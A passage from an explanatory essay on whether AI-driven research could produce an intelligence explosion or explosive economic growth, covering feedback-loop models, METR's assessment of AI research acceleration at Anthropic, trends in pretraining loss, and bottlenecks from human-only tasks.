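| General research | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.98 | 1.33 |

In the first case, the threshold for explosive growth is 13.3% automation, so the usual figure of 13% falls just short.

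Hardware provides two thirds of the total in that case, because chips have improved so much relative to the growth in research effort. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the impact of automating a task in final production. But with the weights above, it has five times the impact of automating a task in final production and nearly ten times the impact of automating a general research task.

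Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. If the total is below 1, the loops multiply growth from outside by 1/(1 − total). This multiplier is 2.5 with 8% automation everywhere and 10 with 12%. The 8% figure roughly fits the column's estimate that this much automation would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The wider economy matters much more with equal automation everywhere than with full automation of software research. General research and production add to AI labour only by raising output, which then pays for chips. If spending on chips stayed constant, the total would be 0.78 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so growth in AI would be explosive without the economic loop if software research were fully automated. With equal automation everywhere, the loop lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 13.3%. Rising chip prices would undo part of that reduction, because extra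 output would buy fewer extra chips.

### How soon, and how reliable?

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% elsewhere leads to a singularity in about six years. If AI does 15% of tasks in every sector, it takes 16 years, and if AI does 20%, it takes nine. (One passage in the paper swaps these last two dates.)

The total for 20% automation is 1.51, higher than the 1.33 for full software automation, yet the singularity comes three years later than it does with full software automation. The total determines whether growth explodes, but not how soon. Full software automation probably leads to a singularity sooner because software was already improving much faster than most other technology. If the total is close to the threshold, an explosion could take many decades.

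The six-year figure is weak partly because its weight on software comes from chess engines. The model sets this weight at 1, but the most careful estimate for the Stockfish engine was 0.83. Using 0.83 lowers the total from 1.33 to 1.16, and a weight below 0.67 would take it below 1. The result therefore still depends heavily on the returns to software research, even though the model includes the whole economy.

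The weight on hardware may be too high. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also start from an *r* of about 5, but that figure covers all the inputs to hardware research. They calculate that if thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the return to thinking alone is about 3. With a weight of 3, AI would have to do 18% of tasks in every sector instead of 13%.

The simulation also implies implausibly high investment rates and introduces all the automation at once. The six years start when AI has already automated all of software research and 5% of everything else, so they aren't a forecast from today.

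### If human tasks become bottlenecks

Another weakness of the condition is that it sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at exactly 1. In that case, if AI can do 13% of tasks, a given percentage increase in AI workers raises output by the same percentage whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. If σ is below 1, the effect shrinks as AI workers are added, because the tasks that only people can do limit output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and think such bottlenecks are important.

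In an extension of the model, growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The task model that Trammell and Korinek present can be used to estimate how fast. To stop the effect of AI labour from fading, the human-only share of tasks has to shrink by about (1 − σ)% for every 1% that AI labour grows.

The table shows what this means if σ is 0.5 and AI starts out able to do half of all tasks.

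| AI labour compared with human labour | Extra output from 1% more AI labour, if AI still does half the tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep this at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 times | 0.01% | 91% |
| 10,000 times | 0.0001% | 99% |

Reaching infinity would require automating everything, because infinite AI labour would matter only if the human-only share had fallen to zero by the date it became infinite.

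This is a demanding pace. According to the column, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If software efficiency also triples every year, the potential supply of AI labour grows nearly tenfold a year. With a σ of 0.5, the human-only share of tasks would then have to halve about every seven months. Within Anthropic's research, it was halving about once a year in 2026, and most industries are presumably slower. Slower growth in AI labour would reduce the required pace, but it would also slow the explosion.

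### Automating production or automating research

Trammell and Korinek compare what happens if machines take over production, research or both. They find that automating production is the more reliable way to raise growth.

The usual objection is that natural resources are limited. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources account for less than 5% of income, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. In their model, the economy's long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. Today that share is about two thirds, so 1% technological progress brings 1.5% growth. If machines did all the work and land earned 5% of income, the same progress would bring 20% growth. If technology improved at a steady rate, this growth would be exponential rather than explosive.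 Resources could also become a much tighter limit as the economy expanded.

Automating research alone has less certain effects. If production still depends on human labour, explosive growth requires an *r* above 1 for technology in general, and the economy-wide estimate is about a third. With that estimate and a population growing by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technological progress from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. A large temporary burst of progress could come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

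When AI does the research and capital also contributes to production, the condition for an explosion is

λ / (1 − α) > β

Here α is capital's share in production, and λ and β mean the same as in the Jones equation. The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75 had an *r* of 0.8, too low for an explosion with fixed compute. If those values applied to technology in general and α were one third, the left side would be 0.9, and growth would explode. The economic loop can therefore make up for returns to research that are somewhat too low. With an *r* of only a third, though, α would have to exceed two thirds, about twice its present level.

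This agrees fairly well with the four-sector condition, in which automating all general research contributes only 0.53. Without automation in software or hardware research, AI would therefore also have to do at least 47% of production.

Trammell and Korinek also describe two ways the economy could hold research back. One is by weakening the incentive to fund it. Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from it until a rival produces something better. If innovations came faster and faster, those profits would become increasingly short-lived, and investors would eventually stop paying. This could be a serious problem for AI companies, because a new model can make the previous one obsolete within months. A government, or a company with a secure monopoly, would have less reason to stop funding research.

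Research may also need information from real economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job. Growth would generate more of this information, but millions of virtual researchers might still have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

### How much would the economy have to invest?

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in order to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. The model includes diminishing returns to research, extra costs for expanding compute quickly, and bottlenecks between tasks.

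*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in *GATE* can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which the paper calls "explosive", requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the 13% threshold, which is the level of automation at which growth starts to keep accelerating, even if it is slow at first.

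The planner's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The reasoning is that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would justify an enormous cost. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's exact numbers, and they consider its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tried three changes that might slow growth:

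- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will be able to do.
- Workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

The first two changes together reduced initial investment to about 15% of world output. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

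That makes the result fairly robust to these obstacles, but *GATE* leaves out others, such as competition between companies and shortages of data. Epoch AI also acknowledges in its announcement of the model that it lets AI replace people in every task without robots or other extra equipment. On the other hand, the model omits AI's contribution to research outside AI, which would speed up growth. It also can't represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine one, because in the model software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%.

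Actual investment is far lower. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The figure is approximate because Epoch AI counts any spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending.

Most of that increase came from devoting a larger share of output to AI, not from AI making the economy larger. A rising share can drive rapid growth in compute for a while, but the share has a limit. Raising it from 1.4% of output to the planner's 24% would be a 17-fold increase. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion. If data-centre investment grew that fast and GDP stayed the same, it would reach 24% of GDP in a little over three years. After that, investment could grow only about as fast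 as the economy, so continued rapid growth would depend on the economic feedback loop.

Falling prices also weaken the loop. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quality-adjusted output of AI models grew about 39-fold in 2025, while the price of a given quality fell by 94%, so the value of that output rose only about 2.4-fold. These estimates are rough, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much compute goes to serving customers. Korinek and McKelvey assume it is half. But the estimates illustrate why a large improvement in AI doesn't increase the money available for chips by as much. Customers get much of the benefit, and it comes back to AI companies only if customers produce more and spend some of the proceeds on AI.

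Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Customers would compare the price of AI with wages instead of with the price of last year's model, so prices might fall more slowly or even rise. More of the growth in AI's abilities would then turn into income that could pay for chips.

### Separate odds for three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the chance of acceleration separately for software, chip technology and chip production, assuming AI has already automated the relevant work. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and factories.

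| Feedback loop | Returns, *r* | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 or slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, they start with the return to thinking of about 3. They double it to 6 because better chips can train smarter AI systems as well as run more of them, then reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They still put the chance of acceleration at only 65%, partly because some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits.

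Chip production has the highest odds of sustaining the process because it doesn't rely on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in robot technology would take *r* above 1. Scarce raw materials could reduce *r*, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such scarcity.

The combined odds are higher because the returns of the three loops add up. If the chances were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the first two loops accelerated by itself, and a 97% chance that at least one of the three did. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give lower figures of 75% and 90% because the loops could fail together. They note that every loop would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out not to help much with research.

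These percentages are judgements from a self-described rough research note and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They aren't independent support for the four-sector model, because the note draws on an earlier version of the same mathematics.

The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate but the slowest to start, because chip factories take years to build. It could therefore contribute little to a short software explosion, but it could sustain a longer intelligence explosion after software gains ran out.

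## Is AI progress already sustaining its own acceleration?

AI already writes code for AI research and earns money that pays for more chips, so the feedback loops exist. It's harder to tell whether they are strong enough to keep progress speeding up, because outside inputs have grown too. AI companies have hired more staff, bought more chips and trained larger models, any of which could make progress faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

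Evidence for self-sustaining acceleration must show that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Suppose better coding agents double the pace of research at two companies. One company then stays at that pace until it gets more chips, while the other soon builds even better agents and doubles its pace again. Anyone who sees only the first doubling can't tell the two companies apart.

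### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three elasticities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

This is their earlier test, rearranged so that the returns to research include the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute.

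They set the returns to research at 1, their earlier estimate. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

There is almost no evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, so they calculate how large this effect would have to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

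### Where the estimate of 9% comes from

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

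If each point raises research effort by 9%, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises effort by about 47%. With returns to research of 1, effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but they don't rule out that it will start to in the near future. They expect the research gain from each point of AI capability to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

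The 9% figure could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would imply only 4.4% per point. Even if staff became four times as productive, research effort might not rise fourfold, because research also needs experimental compute.

However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the test depends on the gain from the next point. If the first eight points made staff 1.25 times as productive and the next eight made them another 3.2 times as productive, the total would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from 3% to 16%, just above the threshold.

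The threshold depends on the returns to research. The table shows the test's results for the estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
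| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. The answer from this calculation is therefore nearly as uncertain as the one from Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of which met both of his conditions for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per point from spending. In a simple model, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much a smarter AI is worth compared with more copies of the same AI. Older studies estimate this measure at between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. AI companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared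 with spending on staff and experiments.

### What the companies report

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI helps their own research. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, including some from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company.

| Reported figure | How the company measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Lines of code | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
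| Claude made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Comparison of Claude's choices with those of human researchers | Some decisions matter far more than others |
| Staff were 4 times as productive | Survey | People may misjudge their own productivity |
| Staff were 12 times as productive with internal models | Informal self-reports | Same problem, with less careful collection |
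| The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months | Compute use | It measures an input, not what the agents achieved |

All of these figures are rising, but none measures how much faster AI is improving. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real work from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

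METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a speed-up of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

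If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute growth hasn't sped up, software progress must have become two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
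3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain, though it roughly matches the 12-fold gain that staff report.

Even a 12-fold gain would probably leave Anthropic below the threshold of 15% per point, because its models have been improving quickly. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on the internal index at 29 points a year. If staff went from no gain to a 12-fold gain in that year, each point added about 9%, the same as the earlier estimate. The true figure would be lower, because AI was already helping staff when the year began. A 12-fold gain would exceed the threshold if the models had gained only 16 points, since 15% per point would then compound to about 9.4-fold. The comparison is rough because the internal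 index may use a different scale from the public one.

The doubling doesn't require a self-sustaining loop either, because a weaker loop still multiplies growth that comes from outside it, as in the four-sector model. A loop with a strength of 0.56 eventually makes software progress 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast. METR's finding therefore fits a loop that greatly speeds up progress but would fade if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

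Some of the speed-up may have other causes. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later. dprkay found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits METR's chart well. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI's help is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

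*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the assessment as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's progress sped up even though growth in its training compute didn't, which counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra compute. But this doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the question "could still go either way".

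### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR published two other sets of results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original tests, and that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

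*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a continuing exponential trend, even one this fast, doesn't show that the growth rate is still rising.

The earlier acceleration probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in time horizons by 40% that October. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, when coding agents were still much weaker. Epoch AI also found that the measures that sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

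AI is weaker at research tasks that are harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. But the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

The other result looks much more like a new acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics.

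In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the new rate four to ten times the old one.

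The ratio looks more dramatic because the old rate was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. The rate since February is less than three times that average.

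### Could more inputs explain the fall in loss?

Steady growth in training compute alone probably can't explain the break in the trend, because the usual scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly. A sudden catch-up could explain it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of mostly human research at once and used compute that it hadn't been able to use well before. The break came at about the same time as a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the product of two years of research.

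Better data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training methods dating from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI may have improved its data a lot before its recent models, perhaps with AI's help. The experiment used only small models and public data, so it can't show how much better data mattered at OpenAI.

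The loss measurements may also be flawed. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published losses may not fully correct for this. The sample of code is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Neither problem clearly explains why loss began to fall so steeply in 2026, but both make the exact ratio less reliable.

Catch-up seems the simplest explanation for a single break, but it should run out as OpenAI uses up its old ideas and spare compute. If loss keeps falling this quickly without faster growth in compute or data, AI-driven research will become a more likely explanation.

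Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers to solve problems, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while barely changing loss.

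The test in Cunningham and colleagues depends on how much better the finished model is at research, so a sharp fall in loss is weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop than an equally sharp rise in capability would be.

### Where is the explosion?

Two months before these results, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam disputed the common belief in the AI industry that self-improving AI will soon cause a sudden takeoff (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam as arguing that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent.

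Public evidence fitted that view fairly well in September 2026. Time horizons were growing quickly but steadily, and Cunningham and colleagues had just estimated that the feedback loop was too weak. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public Anthropic models, taken alone, could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress.

The November evidence weakens Naam's position. When METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, a single jump no longer explained the data. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

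Some experts had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%.

But Anthropic's threshold measures how fast progress is, not whether it can keep speeding up without more people and chips. Naam still seems right that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion is under way. The claim that one isn't imminent is much less certain, because a modest rise in what each ECI point adds to research could cross the threshold.

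### Data that would settle most of the dispute

AI companies could resolve much of this by publishing figures they probably already have or could collect. The table is based mainly on requests from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Data | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each major model since 2024 | How much recent progress came from larger training runs |
| Gains in software efficiency at several sizes of training run | Whether software would keep improving with fixed compute |
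| Number of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Yearly spending on experiments and on running AI researchers | How fast total research effort is growing, and how much of it comes from AI |
| Research output of teams given models of different ability | How much each extra ECI point adds to research |
| Share of technical advances that AI made, and their size | Whether AI makes important discoveries or mostly small improvements |

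A price index for research inputs would also help.

An experiment with models of different ability would help most, because it would measure the part of the loop with the least evidence. A company could randomly give some teams its newest model and others an older one for a few weeks. If the models were one point apart, the company would have to tell a 9% gain from a 15% gain, which is hard in noisy research data. If they were five points apart, the same rates, compounded, would produce gains of 54% and 101%, which are much easier to tell apart.

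The efficiency figures would need dates and a clear description of the method. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why. Some inventions help most at large scale, so a company that compares today's methods with those from several years ago at today's scale may credit software with gains that depended on more compute. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, when training runs have grown only a little, so the error would be small. Publishing the comparisons would let others check whether he is right.

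METR has already seen some of this information at Anthropic, including data on training compute and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic said it removed details from the public report to avoid helping other developers move faster.

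## Would other abilities and the economy grow as fast?

Anthropic's AI may be improving twice as fast as before, though not necessarily at everything. Chalmers's second condition is that increases in the self-amplifying ability (G) must also increase other abilities people care about (H), such as doing science or running a business. He left open how closely G and H rise together. If AI gets better at improving AI and at little else, most people might hardly notice the explosion.

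### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop runs only through the narrow ones. Better algorithms make AI better at research, which leads to better algorithms, even if AI isn't good at anything else.

How fast broad capabilities grow depends on how much they gain from better algorithms:

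growth in broad capability = pass-through × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If the pass-through stays constant, both kinds of capability accelerate together. If it falls faster than efficiency growth speeds up, broad capability grows more slowly even during a software explosion.

Suppose returns to research are high enough that each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last, as in the earlier example with *r* = 1.2. The first doubling takes six months and makes AI 10% better at ordinary work, but each later doubling brings a gain 20% smaller than the one before.

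| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes | Gain in broad capability | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 10% | 1.7% |
| 5th | 4.5 months | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| 10th | 3.2 months | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 20th | 1.6 months | 0.14% | 0.09% |

After 20 doublings, the software is a million times as efficient, but AI is only 62% better at ordinary work, and it will never be more than 63% better. In Chalmers's terms, G would not even loosely track H. If each gain were only 5% smaller than the last, broad capability would speed up too.

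Cunningham and colleagues guess that the pass-through isn't changing much, because AI's benchmark scores have risen steadily with computing power over many orders of magnitude. This is some evidence that abilities rise together, but benchmarks cover only tasks that people have found a way to score, and the worry is mainly about the other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

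### Can AI practise what nobody can score?

AI companies train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer. For example, a program either passes its tests or doesn't, so a model can make millions of attempts at writing one and learn from the results. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce superhuman ability at other kinds of work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

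Reed argues that AI gets good at what it practises, and that companies lack the data to let it practise most jobs. The internet contains huge amounts of actual code, but for tasks like negotiating a treaty or raising money for a company, it mostly contains writing about the task. An algorithm that learns more from each example doesn't help if it has no examples to learn from.

Simulated practice has a similar problem, because AI researchers working only inside a data centre couldn't tell whether a new model was really better at the job. Scores can mislead even in programming. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Other information doesn't exist until customers or voters choose. Reed therefore expects progress in most fields to depend on companies putting AI to work in the real economy, which takes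 time.

The main reply is that better AI researchers could create the missing training. Reed cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, in which an engineer spends a week building each environment to fix one failure in a leading model. A thousand AI engineers working at that speed could build 52,000 environments a year. This is a good reply where training is limited by engineering time, but not where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

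AI researchers might also invent a better way to learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. An AI like that could pick up a job the way a new employee does. Reed doubts that researchers could choose the best such algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have customers who bring them real problems, and an AI that learns quickly wouldn't need to practise every job beforehand. Reed's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a delay than to expect broad abilities to stay far behind, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

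### What AI achieved in 2026, and what companies gained

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that a narrow acceleration might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while messier fields progressed slowly. According to overfeed.news, an OpenAI model has already produced groundbreaking work in mathematics.

Mathematics is outside AI research, so this is some evidence for Chalmers's correlation. But proofs are relatively easy to check, and AI companies have put a lot of effort directly into mathematics, so we can't tell from this success whether an AI that improved only at AI research would have become good at other things too.

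Abilities can differ a lot even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI companies' own tests, in which models generally did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. Bug fixes, like optimisation results, are usually easy to check, so easy checking doesn't guarantee that two abilities improve together. They also cite one study in which AI's ideas for AI research scored well against people's, and another that found weaknesses in both AI's research judgement and its execution.

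The measured effects on business are small so far. The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

This survey is weak evidence about what AI can do. Companies take time to change how they work, and for most of those three years AI was much less capable than it is now. Customers also get some of the benefit without paying for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The results suggest that the benefit to users is well above the companies' revenue.

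### Why output could lag behind ability

Even if AI became very good at most jobs, the economy might not grow nearly as fast as AI's abilities. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

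Jones calls such tasks *weak links*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They and the Baumol effect both arise because plenty of one thing can't replace another. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's observation that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers. Perhaps the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

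Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and all cognitive work for about a third.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
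|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All work (67%) | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely good AI in every office job would make the economy only 19% larger. But the formula assumes that the replaced workers do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. Retraining that many people would take years, so the gain may be closer to 19% at first.

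These are one-time gains. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private sector since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the work.

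The choice between these two histories makes an enormous difference, and AI might not follow either. The history is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement".

### Signs of a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for evidence that computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply. He wrote that the main question is whether information can replace other inputs. If it can, productivity growth should rise, and owners of machines and software should receive a growing share of income.

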